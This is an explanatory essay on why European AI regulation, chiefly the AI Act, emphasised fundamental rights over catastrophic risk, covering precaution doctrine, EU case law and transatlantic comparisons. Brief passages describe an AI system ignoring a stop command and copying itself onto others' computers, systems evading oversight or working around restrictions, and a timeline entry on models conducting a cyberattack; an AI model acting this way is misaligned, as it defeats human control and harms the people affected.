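# Why European precaution on AI centered on fundamental rights rather than catastrophic risk

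## What is surprising about Europe's approach to AI risk?

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, which its institutions negotiated between 2021 and 2024 and which applies in stages. The Act grew out of two older kinds of European law. Product safety law requires manufacturers to show that products such as lifts and toys meet set requirements before selling them. Fundamental rights law protects people against harms such as discrimination and intrusion into their private lives. Most of the Act therefore deals with systems that sort job applications, score exams, recognise faces or steer machinery. Only a small part, added late, deals with the danger that a very capable system might kill people in huge numbers or that its makers might be unable to stop it.

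Europe's focus on fundamental rights rather than catastrophic risk looks odd because the EU has a reputation for acting early against dangers that scientists have not yet confirmed. It looks even odder beside the United States, where many of the people who warned of an AI catastrophe were enthusiastic about technology, and some ran the companies building AI.

The contrast held from roughly 2018 to 2025, but official positions moved in 2026. On 14 September, the US president dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity, ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). A week later, leaders from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose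 model can perform many different tasks and be built into many different products.) European leaders have therefore partly left the position that people have in mind when they ask why Europe ignores the worst dangers of AI.

### A hiring tool and a system nobody can stop

Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants. The developer trained it on the company's past decisions, which mostly favored men, so it learned to mark down CVs that mention a women's sports team. A woman it rejects for this reason has suffered discrimination, even though nobody intended it. Non-discrimination is one of the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, along with privacy and a fair trial. She will probably never learn what happened. The European Commission's page on the *AI Act* gives this as a reason for the law: people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment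 in hiring or public benefits hard to detect. Once somebody detects it, though, the remedies are familiar. A regulator can order the software off the market, a court can award compensation, and the developer can fix the model.

Suppose a developer has built a system that writes and runs its own programs. Engineers notice it doing something they never asked for and send the command to stop, but it has already copied itself onto computers they do not own, and it carries on. This is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm summary of an international scientific assessment, lists systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans among the conditions for it. Definitions vary widely, and some would count an episode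 that engineers end within hours.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a vast scale, such as mass death. Extinction risk is the extreme case, in which no humans survive. Loss of control is a separate risk, though people often confuse it with these two. A runaway system might do little damage before engineers delete the last copy, and a perfectly obedient model could contribute to a catastrophe if somebody used it to design a pathogen. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, mentions both misuse, including for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy, "including loss of control". A government can work hard on AI-assisted bioweapons and still think that talk of extinction is silly, so its attitude to one of these risks is weak evidence of its attitude to the others.

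Discrimination by the hiring tool is also easier to demonstrate than the risk of extinction. An investigator can test the tool today by feeding it matched CVs from men and women and comparing the scores. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to study, so the case for taking that risk seriously has to rest on argument, forecasts and smaller incidents that may or may not resemble it. Yet precaution is supposed to deal with threats before they are proven.

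### Precaution and its rival

The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious possible harm before scientists have established whether it is real. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, authorities may use it to stop distribution of a product or order its withdrawal when the data do not allow a complete evaluation of the risk.

Beyond that core, the wording varies. The Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at the UN's 1992 environmental summit, says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, a statement by environmental advocates later that decade, is more demanding because it doesn't require the harm to be serious and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. EPRS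 (2015), the European Parliament's research service, found no universally accepted definition and reported that most experts do not read the principle as requiring bans or a reversed burden of proof. In February 2000, the European Commission took a fairly moderate line, asking for "reasonable grounds for concern" while extending the principle from the environment to human, animal and plant health.

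The philosopher Max More quoted both the Rio and the Wingspread wordings in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) in order to attack them. He had drafted the proactionary principle as a counter-rule after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, an American organisation whose members hoped technology would overcome ageing and other human limits. An earlier draft lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the summit's keynote participants and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among its supporters. The principle protects the freedom to innovate and requires decision makers to weigh the losses caused by restriction, including the benefits of technologies that never arrive. "The burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures," More wrote. His first complaint against the precautionary principle was that it "always assumes worst-case scenarios".

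More also set out an order of priority among threats. He would have authorities deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and with immediate threats before distant ones. Both rules put the hiring tool ahead of the unstoppable system, although he also favoured acting on risks to human life and on irreversible effects, which would raise the unstoppable system's priority. Still, a reader who knew only More's preference for the proven and the immediate might guess that it had produced something like the AI Act's list of concerns. The Act differs from More on the burden of proof. It makes developers of high-risk systems (those that are safety parts of regulated products or have listed sensitive uses, such as hiring) show that they comply, which is what More objected to.

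### The puzzle in three claims

The sense that Europe and America have somehow swapped places depends on three claims:

1. A society with a precautionary tradition should worry most about the worst outcomes.
2. Europe instead regulated everyday harms to rights and safety.
3. Fear of AI catastrophe came from American technology enthusiasts.

Precaution might be expected to focus on extinction, because the principle lets a threat's seriousness and irreversibility justify action under uncertainty, and extinction is about as serious and irreversible as a threat can be. More's complaint about worst cases supports the same expectation, though he opposes the principle. But officials may not fear every threat that the principle would let them act on. European authorities developed it for chemicals, food and other hazards to health and nature, and a requirement of reasonable grounds for concern might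 exclude a danger that nobody has observed, however large. Or perhaps no society is cautious about everything, and Europeans, like Americans, are careful about some risks and relaxed about others.

There is a great deal of evidence that Europe put everyday harms first. The European Commission describes four levels of risk in the AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, indiscriminately scraping images to build facial recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work. None of the nine concerns an AI system escaping its developers' control. *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, traces Europe's emphasis on fundamental rights, safety and trustworthy, human-centred AI to a 2020 Commission white paper.

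The everyday harms that the AI Act covers can be serious. Its high-risk category includes AI components in transport and robot-assisted surgery, where a failure can kill. The Act also sets separate duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models, but everyday harms came first and got most of the attention. In 2026, however, the EU postponed applying the high-risk rules to stand-alone systems, such as CV-sorting software, until December 2027.

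The claim about American enthusiasts is the loosest of the three, though it has some basis. ABC News reported that those calling for more government oversight in September 2026 included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who all head companies that build frontier models. Amodei had just published an essay arguing for slower development. This is unexpected from an industry, and Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, called the risks overblown, so enthusiasm for the technology does not always lead to fear of it. The claim also fails to separate where the fear began from who voiced it most loudly by the 2020s. Americans could have been the loudest by then without having been the only source of the fear.

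If one of these claims is false, much of the puzzle disappears. For example, if European precaution never extended to dangers without some minimum of evidence, then the EU did what one would expect from its doctrine, and it is the American enthusiasts' behaviour that needs explaining.

### Who acts in Europe

"Europe" in this argument usually means the European Union, which has 27 member states and several bodies that speak for it. The European Commission, led by Ursula von der Leyen since 2019, is the executive. It proposes laws and oversees their application. Citizens directly elect the European Parliament, and ministers from the national governments make up the Council of the EU. After the Commission proposes a law like the AI Act, Parliament and the Council each settle on their own amendments, and their negotiators then bargain until both can approve one text. The European Council, a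 separate body despite the similar name, brings together the heads of state and government. It sets general direction but passes no laws.

Because of this division of labour, a law's first draft and final form can reflect different people's worries. The Commission drafted the AI Act before the release of ChatGPT, and Parliament and Council finished it afterwards. The AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, then became responsible for supervising general-purpose models.

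National governments also run their own diplomacy and remain responsible for their own national security. President Emmanuel Macron was speaking for France when he hosted the Paris summit of February 2025 and promoted investment over safety, although von der Leyen gave a similar message there.

The United Kingdom, which left the EU in January 2020 and does not have the AI Act in its law, took a different approach. In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, which focused on advanced models. Any explanation of the EU's focus based on something Europeans in general share also has to account for Britain.

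### Timeline, 2016 to November 2026

Most of the dates for the AI Act's passage come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The date of Parliament's final vote comes from the law firm Reed Smith (2024), and the date of its negotiating position comes from Niestadt's *Artificial intelligence act*, a page from Parliament's research service. The dates for the AI Office and the start of the rules on general-purpose models come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Timeline of Developments*, and those for the first three AI summits come from CSIS.

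- April 2016: The EU adopts the General Data Protection Regulation, its main privacy law.
- February 2017: Parliament asks the Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics.
- April 2018: The Commission publishes its first strategy for AI.
- April 2019: The Commission's expert group on AI issues ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI".
- 31 January 2020: The United Kingdom leaves the EU.
- February 2020: The Commission publishes its white paper on AI.
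- 1–2 October 2020: EU heads of government ask the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems.
- 21 April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 6 December 2022: The Council agrees its position on the Act.
- May 2023: Leading AI scientists and executives sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- June 2023: Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the Act.
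- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit.
- 9 December 2023: Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement after three days of talks.
- 21 February 2024: The Commission launches the AI Office.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the Act.
- 21 May 2024: The Council gives final approval, on the day that a second AI summit opens in Seoul.
- 1 August 2024: The Act enters into force.
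- February 2025: The first eight prohibitions take effect.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance for makers of general-purpose models.
- August 2025: The Act's rules on general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 29 June 2026: The Council approves amendments that delay the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.
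- July 2026: OpenAI models carry out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.
- 2 August 2026: Most of the Act's remaining rules come into force.
- 14 September 2026: President Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax.
- 16 September 2026: Von der Leyen proposes talks with the main AI labs on how to "pace the frontier", a plan in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026).
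- 21 September 2026: European and other leaders publish the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.
- 9 November 2026: Nine governments, including France and the United Kingdom, sign the Paris Declaration with nine AI companies; the United States joins the talks but does not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

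## Does European precaution cover unproven catastrophes?

Precaution in Europe is both a philosophical position and a legal rule, and the two treat the risk of extinction differently. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought an action should be forbidden if there was a serious possibility that it would end humanity. EU judges require scientific evidence first and reject measures based on conjecture alone. The expectation that Europe would lead on preventing AI catastrophe therefore fits Jonas's philosophy much better than it fits the case law.

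### Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older ethics dealt with people who live near one another in time and space, while modern technology changes the conditions of life for people not yet born. Because its effects reach further than anyone can predict, decision makers often face a good forecast and a bad one and cannot confirm either. Jonas wrote that they should give the bad forecast priority when the stakes are high enough.

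He argued partly that technological mistakes are hard to correct. Evolution proceeds in small steps, so its errors stay small, whereas engineers take large steps and may never get the chance to undo their errors. Technologies also gather momentum once people depend on them, so a society has much less freedom to stop using them than it had to start.

Jonas's strictest rule comes from an argument about betting. Almost every action puts other people's interests at some risk, and ordinary life would be impossible without such risks. But he thought that no one may stake everything other people have, except to save them from something worse. A government may risk the nation's survival in a war against an enemy who means to destroy it, but not to make the nation richer. He allowed no bet at all on humanity's survival, because he held that humanity has an unconditional duty to go on existing. Building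 an AI that was expected to cure most diseases but might kill everyone would break this rule, however small the chance of disaster.

The rule's requirements are less clear when inaction is dangerous too. Suppose somebody argues that only advanced AI could stop a future pandemic that would otherwise end humanity. Developing the AI and not developing it would then both risk humanity's survival, and a rule against taking that risk would forbid both.

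Jonas's book was widely read in West Germany, but it cannot have been the origin of the legal principle, because West German clean-air law had required precaution (*Vorsorge*) since 1974, before the book was published.

### What EU law asks for before officials act

The principle appears once in the EU's treaties. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bases environmental policy on it, without a definition. Most of the working detail comes from the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Communication is guidance and does not bind the courts, but it sets out a procedure:

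1. Officials identify a harmful effect that a product, process or phenomenon might have.
2. Scientists evaluate the danger as completely as they can. They ask what harm is possible, how severe it becomes at different levels of exposure and who is exposed, and they combine the answers into a description of the risk. They also record what they do not know.
3. Officials check whether the evaluation leaves the risk uncertain. If scientists can determine it, ordinary regulation is enough. The precautionary principle is for cases in which they suspect a cause but have not demonstrated it.
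4. Officials decide whether to act and, if so, choose a measure in proportion to the level of protection they want. They compare the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and they revise the measure as evidence comes in.

Much of what the European Commission has written about precaution favours people who want action against catastrophic risk. The Commission wrote that the lack of a numerical probability does not justify inaction, and that officials should take account of the views of a credible minority of scientists. It wanted them to consider effects that will appear only in ten or twenty years, or that will fall on future generations, because nobody can reduce such risks after exposure. It accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

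Catastrophic AI risk also fits the principle's subject matter, since the Communication covers health as well as the environment. A pandemic that starts with an AI-designed pathogen would clearly threaten human health, while biased hiring software does not obviously do so. On subject matter alone, the principle covers catastrophe more naturally than it covers the rights violations that the EU regulated first.

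But the Commission left the decision to politicians. It called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "eminently political" and counted funding research, informing the public and doing nothing as legitimate responses. So an official who follows the whole procedure for AI and then only commissions a study has still applied the precautionary principle.

### Why conjecture is not enough

In 1998 the Council of the EU banned several antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, which made one of the antibiotics, challenged the ban in court, partly because the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health. The Court of First Instance (2002), now the General Court, upheld the ban.

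Under the court's case law, authorities can take preventive measures without conclusive evidence that a risk is real or that its effects would be serious. But they may not base a measure on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case law, quotes the key passages.

Precaution lets authorities act before a harm is proven, but not on conjecture alone, mainly because nobody can prove that a product carries no risk. Pfizer, for example, could never have shown that its antibiotic would harm no one. If imagining a harm were enough, authorities could ban whatever they liked, and a court could not tell a cautious ban from an arbitrary one. A scientific evaluation gives judges something to check. It also makes later review possible, because new data can weaken a suspicion based on data but cannot rule out a bare possibility.

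There was some evidence against the antibiotics, but it was incomplete. Scientists knew that bacteria can exchange resistance genes, but had not settled how often resistance passed from livestock to people or how much illness resulted.

A thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that turns the world into paper clips looks a lot like what the judges ruled out. Laboratory results that show a model helping with a pathogen, or working around its developers' restrictions, look more like the resistance genes. Getting from such results to extinction takes further steps, some of which may be conjecture. Under the *Pfizer* test, whether the EU may act against AI catastrophe therefore depends on the evidence, which has changed a great deal since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

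Later in 2002 the same court decided *Artegodan*, a case about anti-obesity drugs that the Commission had ordered off the market. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote the judges as extending precaution to "all the Community's spheres of activity", so that it protects health and consumer safety as well as the environment. The judges also wrote that authorities must put such protection ahead of economic interests. The judgment contains one of the broadest statements of precaution in EU case law, but the Court of First Instance still annulled the Commission's decisions, in part because the Commission had acted beyond its powers.

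### Sunstein's exception for catastrophe

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, best known in this debate as a critic, attacked strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). These versions demand regulation whenever an activity might cause serious harm. Sunstein argued that, taken literally, they forbid everything, because every option carries some possible harm. A pesticide may poison people, but banning it may shrink harvests or push farmers towards a worse chemical. By his account, the principle would therefore rule out regulation, inaction and "every step in between". He thought people find guidance in it only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

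Sunstein nevertheless made an exception, which he called the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign probabilities. In these cases, regulators should keep a large margin of safety and require less evidence than usual that the harm is likely, but still choose the cheapest measures that work. Sunstein therefore takes the cost of precautions into account, whereas Jonas would have refused to run such a risk whatever it cost to avoid.

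Druzin and colleagues point out that opponents of regulating AI for existential risk, such as the law professor John McGinnis, rely on *Laws of Fear*, even though Sunstein's exception seems to describe exactly that risk. The criticism is fair, but the exception does not settle how plausible a catastrophe must be to count as a potential one, and most of the disagreement about AI is over that question.

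### One choice under three rules

An example with imaginary figures shows how far these approaches diverge. A government uses software to decide one million benefit claims a year, and an audit finds that it wrongly refuses 20,000 of them (2 per cent). Human reviewers would catch half of these errors, preventing 10,000 wrongful refusals a year. For the same money, the government could impose controls on frontier models that rule out one particular catastrophe that would kill ten million people. Nobody knows the yearly probability of this catastrophe, *p*.

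An official who goes by expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability. The reviewers prevent 10,000 wrongful refusals. The controls prevent 10,000,000 × *p* deaths. Comparing them takes an exchange rate, so suppose that one death is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals. (Many human rights lawyers would reject any such rate.) The controls are then worth 10,000,000,000 × *p* refusals, and the two options break even when

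*p* = 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = one in a million.

The controls do a hundred times as much good as the reviewers if *p* is one in ten thousand, but only a hundredth as much if it is one in a hundred million. Reasonable people could believe either figure, so the official has replaced one unanswerable question with another. Assuming a worse catastrophe doesn't help, because if it would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, the controls do more good at almost any *p* above zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Druzin and colleagues cite, similarly argues that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice.

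Worst-case reasoning leaves *p* out. The official compares the worst outcome under each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With the reviewers, the worst outcome includes ten million deaths. With the controls, it is 20,000 wrongful refusals, so the official chooses the controls whether *p* is one in ten or one in a trillion. But if the controls only halved the probability, the worst outcome would include ten million deaths either way, and the official would choose the reviewers because they spare 10,000 people a wrongful refusal.

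(Jonas's absolute ban would not apply to ten million deaths, terrible as they would be, because humanity would survive. It would apply to extinction.)

Officials who follow the EU test do not have to rank the two dangers. They don't need the precautionary principle for the wrongful refusals, because the audit has measured them, but the catastrophe has to go through the four steps. Suppose the feared catastrophe is mass death from an engineered pathogen. If laboratory tests show that frontier models help people make pathogens, scientists can evaluate the danger and report that *p* remains unknown, and officials are then free to impose the controls. If the whole case is a story about what some future model might do, the controls fail at the evaluation step. The two cases differ only in the quality of the evidence, since *p* is equally unknown in both.

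Legislators can act on a measured error rate without asking whether their evidence is good enough to justify precaution. They can therefore address everyday harms before catastrophic ones, even if every official involved believes that a catastrophe could happen.

### Does international law already require action?

*Pfizer* and the Communication mostly concern what authorities may do. Druzin and colleagues, who teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction.

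Their argument runs roughly as follows. Many AI experts fear extinction and nobody can rule it out, which meets the Rio Declaration's threshold of serious or irreversible damage. The precautionary principle has spread from environmental treaties to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, so it is now a general principle of international law. International judges have also linked it to due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control do no harm. The right to life offers a practical way to enforce that duty, because human rights courts can hear complaints against states, while other tribunals with jurisdiction over AI might be hard to find.

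When small island states faced demands for proof of the danger from climate change, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN answered in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." That is also a good reply to anyone who would rather wait for proof of catastrophic AI risk.

It is harder to show that precaution requires action than that it permits it. Perhaps the best authority for such a duty is a 2011 opinion on states that sponsor mining on the ocean floor, in which the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea required precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights faulted Romania for failing to assess the dangers of a gold-processing plant that used cyanide. In a case about electronic cigarettes, EU judges wrote that legislators had to act once they knew of "serious scientific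 information" about possible risks. These cases involve existing industries and physical hazards that scientists can study. Courts could extend them to extinction by future AI systems, but none has, and the cigarette judgment makes the duty depend on scientific information.

Lawyers also disagree about how broadly the principle applies. Druzin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who holds that in general international law it applies only to the environment, and a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that in 2006 found its legal status still in dispute. They favor requiring developers to prove their systems safe, but concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a shift in the burden of proof from a precautionary approach.

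Their evidence of the risk is uneven. They stress a general agreement that the risk of extinction is "non-zero", but so is the risk of almost anything, and *Pfizer* excludes this kind of reasoning. Expert concern is better evidence, and they cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that many researchers are worried, but it provides little information about how the harm would come about, which a scientific evaluation is supposed to examine.

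Challengers in the EU have sometimes invoked the precautionary principle to argue that authorities had done too little. In 2007 judges annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden objected that it did not protect health well enough. In *Blaise* (2019), judges considered whether the EU's main pesticide law was precautionary enough and upheld it. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that the courts' use of quantitative thresholds for regulatory acts is legally sound but does not do the principle justice. Both disputes concerned an existing approval or law. Before the AI Act, somebody who wanted the EU to legislate against AI catastrophe had nothing comparable to challenge in court.

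Even a firm duty would leave open what states have to do. Druzin and colleagues write that the AI Act does not address the risk of a system escaping human control, although they mention its requirement that people be able to stop a high-risk system. The Commission reads the Act differently. In a press release quoted in *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS, it says that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons. If the standard is due diligence, the EU can plausibly claim to have started meeting it.

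The international argument can help a state defend its own precautions, but it is of little help in forcing a reluctant state to act. In disputes over hormones in beef and over asbestos, WTO judges accepted that governments may act in good faith on a minority opinion from respected scientists. A state that restricted frontier models could cite those rulings if it faced a trade complaint.

### Precaution in and around the AI Act

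The AI Act does not name the precautionary principle in its articles or its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law). EU legislators do name it when they want to, as in the first article of the pesticide law at issue in *Blaise*.

Some scholars infer the precautionary principle from the AI Act's outright bans on practices such as social scoring, although the bans don't name it. That reading is open to doubt, because the principle is meant for dangers where further research could change legislators' minds. They banned these practices largely as violations of European values, and new research would probably not have changed their decision.

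Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue that the Act as a whole implies a "severity-first" approach, which would allow it to cover unlikely disasters. But they found no method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines, and they warn that developers could exploit this gap to place their own systems in a lower category. Without such a method, the definition is hard to apply to a catastrophe whose probability is unknown.

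The Commission introduced the precautionary principle through its 2025 guidelines on the Act's bans. They cite Article 191(2) in explaining that officials should consider indirect and systemic effects as well as immediate ones when judging whether manipulative AI causes "significant harm". In *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, Gulotta (2026) describes this as the Commission's first reference to the principle in relation to AI, and an unexpected one. She wants the principle used much more, and argues that where a technology could seriously undermine fundamental rights, the only option may be to refrain from using it until scientists are certain that it is safe.

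Gulotta's examples include deepfakes on platforms that children use and the effects of AI in schools on their development, but not extinction. A European lawyer can therefore call for stronger precaution on AI and still mean the protection of rights. However, Gulotta reads EU case law as a sliding scale, where judges require more or less scientific support depending on the value at risk, although purely hypothetical risks remain irrelevant. If judges applied that scale to human survival, they would presumably ask for less evidence than for almost anything else.

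European precaution comes closest to covering catastrophic risk in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign its safety and security chapter recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks that nobody can yet assess fully from the available data. They agree to consider how quickly people are adopting models and where research is heading when they identify such risks. They also agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier their existing models have reached, and they may use surveys and forecasts to do so. The drafters, among them the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, thus accepted forecasts as evidence about models that nobody had built. A forecast that extends measured trends is more than conjecture, so relying on one need not conflict with *Pfizer*.

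## Are Europeans more cautious than Americans?

The EU has a precautionary principle in its treaties, but that does not make it more cautious in practice. When researchers compared the rules on a hundred randomly chosen risks, they found almost no average difference between Europe and the United States, because each was stricter about some of them. Americans also report more worry about AI than most Europeans do. People who are surprised that Europe did not lead on AI catastrophe are therefore relying on a mostly wrong generalisation that Europeans are more cautious.

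### A hundred risks drawn at random

People who think of Europe as more cautious usually have genetically modified food or hormone-treated beef in mind. Those cases became famous because Europe and America fought over them, so they are a poor guide to the many risks that never made the news. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) therefore uses cases picked at random.

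They first gathered 403 lists of risks to draw from, taken from 252 publications, mostly academic work on how people perceive risk. After removing duplicates and risks from other parts of the world, they had 2,878 risks, ranging from nuclear power to police work. Most were risks to the environment, health and safety. They drew 100 of the 2,878 and looked up the American and Western European rules on each.

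For each year from 1970 to 2004, a risk scored +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. If the United States restricted a chemical in 1975 and Europe matched it in 1990, that risk would score −1 for fifteen years and 0 for the other twenty, averaging −15 ÷ 35, or about −0.43. The average therefore reflects how early each side acted as well as which side was stricter. Two researchers scored every risk separately and then settled their disagreements by discussion. They also rated their own confidence so the team could give doubtful scores less weight.

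The average over all the risks and years was −0.02, or +0.04 with the confidence weights. Neither figure differs from zero by more than chance could explain. Individual risks followed very different paths:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
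| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complicated | 12 |

Europe became somewhat stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but by 2004 it led by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The whole change since the early 1970s was no bigger than if three to six of the hundred risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Even that change may partly reflect how the data were collected. The team worked in the United States and could find old American rules more easily than old European ones, which would have made America look stricter in the 1970s than it was.

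The method has other weaknesses. Twelve of the 33 ties are risks on which the researchers found no rules. They compared rules on paper without checking whether anybody enforced them. They also counted every risk equally, so a government that was strict only about the deadliest risks would have got little credit for it. The scores stop in 2004, before the EU adopted its main chemicals law and its main privacy law.

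For AI, the choice of risks to study matters more than any of this. Hammitt and colleagues left out publications that dealt only with risks outside the environment, health and safety, so their list probably contains little about privacy or discrimination. Europeans could care more than Americans about rights even if they are no more cautious about chemicals and car crashes. The sample is also weak evidence about catastrophes, because it includes only one global risk, on which Europe was stricter.

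### Vogel's case for a European turn

The political scientist David Vogel argues in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), which he summarised for The Regulatory Review, that Europe overtook America as the stricter regulator around 1990. From 1960 to 1990, he wrote, the United States usually had the tougher rules, for example on pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. After that, the EU went further on GM crops, toxic chemicals, hormones in beef and antibiotics in animal feed (the ban that Pfizer challenged in court).

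Vogel's first explanation is that Europeans became alarmed about risks more often than Americans did. His second is that American politicians split along party lines over regulation, while European conservatives often supported stricter rules. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he pointed to 1995, when Republicans took the majority in Congress and the environmentally minded Sweden, Finland and Austria joined the EU. He also thought that American procedures guard mainly against false positives, where regulators restrict something harmless, while European officials, after several scandals, had come to worry more about false negatives, where regulators let something dangerous through.

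Failing to prevent an AI catastrophe would be an enormous false negative. If Vogel is right, it is surprising that the EU paid so little attention to that risk.

Hammitt, Wiener and two others had meanwhile edited *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which combines the quantitative comparison with about a dozen case studies. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) replied to Vogel that the two books mostly agree where they cover the same risk. But they objected that he could not establish a trend from a few hand-picked cases, and noted that only five of the hundred randomly chosen risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

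Vogel answered that he was writing about important risks that businesses cause. Wiener and colleagues went back to their sample, counted at least 80 risks with business causes, and found the same five switches among them, or 6 per cent. On importance, they argued that tobacco and fine-particle air pollution damage health more than any other risks in either book, and that the United States has been more cautious than Europe on both since 1990. They conceded that Europe has been more cautious on climate change. They also doubted that new procedures could explain a turn in 1990, because American presidents had required cost-benefit assessments of new rules since Carter and Reagan, and the EU introduced its own in 2001.

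Wiener and colleagues make the stronger case about regulation as a whole. Their result is less decisive for AI. As a new commercial technology that politicians argue about, AI has more in common with Vogel's cases than with most entries on Wiener's list, which includes police work. But Vogel chose his cases himself, and a random sample of controversial technologies might look quite different.

### Strict about some things, relaxed about others

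Each society is cautious about some risks and relaxed about others, a finding known as selective precaution. In *The Reality of Precaution*, a synthesis of the book of the same name, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) conclude that Europe's reputation for greater caution is based largely on stereotypes.

Two food controversies from around the 1990s show that whether Europe or the United States was more cautious depended on the risk. The EU restricted both growing and eating GM crops, while Americans were fairly unconcerned about them. But the United States was stricter about mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that people can catch from infected beef. According to Wiener and colleagues, it took a stricter line than Europe on British beef, and an even stricter one on the risk of blood donors passing on the human form of the disease. The Food and Drug Administration called its blood donation policy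 "precautionary".

The pattern extends beyond health. *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (Sunstein, 2005) gives the example of the Iraq war. The American and British governments acted against an unproven threat, while France and Germany wanted clearer evidence. Sunstein thinks every country has to be selective about precautions because they carry risks of their own.

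The EU's strictness about GM food is therefore a weak reason to expect it to be strict about catastrophic risks from AI. Explaining Europe's approach to AI requires causes specific to AI, much as Wiener and colleagues explain other regulations by the particular crises, people and institutions involved.

### How a society picks its dangers

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked in *Risk and Culture* (1983) how people decide what to guard against, given that nobody can know every danger. A review in The New York Review of Books retells their example of a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning as dangers. Douglas and Wildavsky did not think this was stupid, or that Western societies worry only about their greatest risks. They argued that a danger becomes a popular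 cause because particular groups campaign about it.

Sunstein puts more weight on memorable events. People often judge how likely a harm is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In one experiment he describes, people read about an illness, "Hyposcenia-B", that was supposedly spreading on the local campus. Some read that it caused muscle aches and severe headaches, and others that it caused an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system, which are harder to picture. Everyone then imagined having the illness for three weeks and wrote a description. Those who had read about the aches and headaches thought they were much more likely to catch it than the others did.

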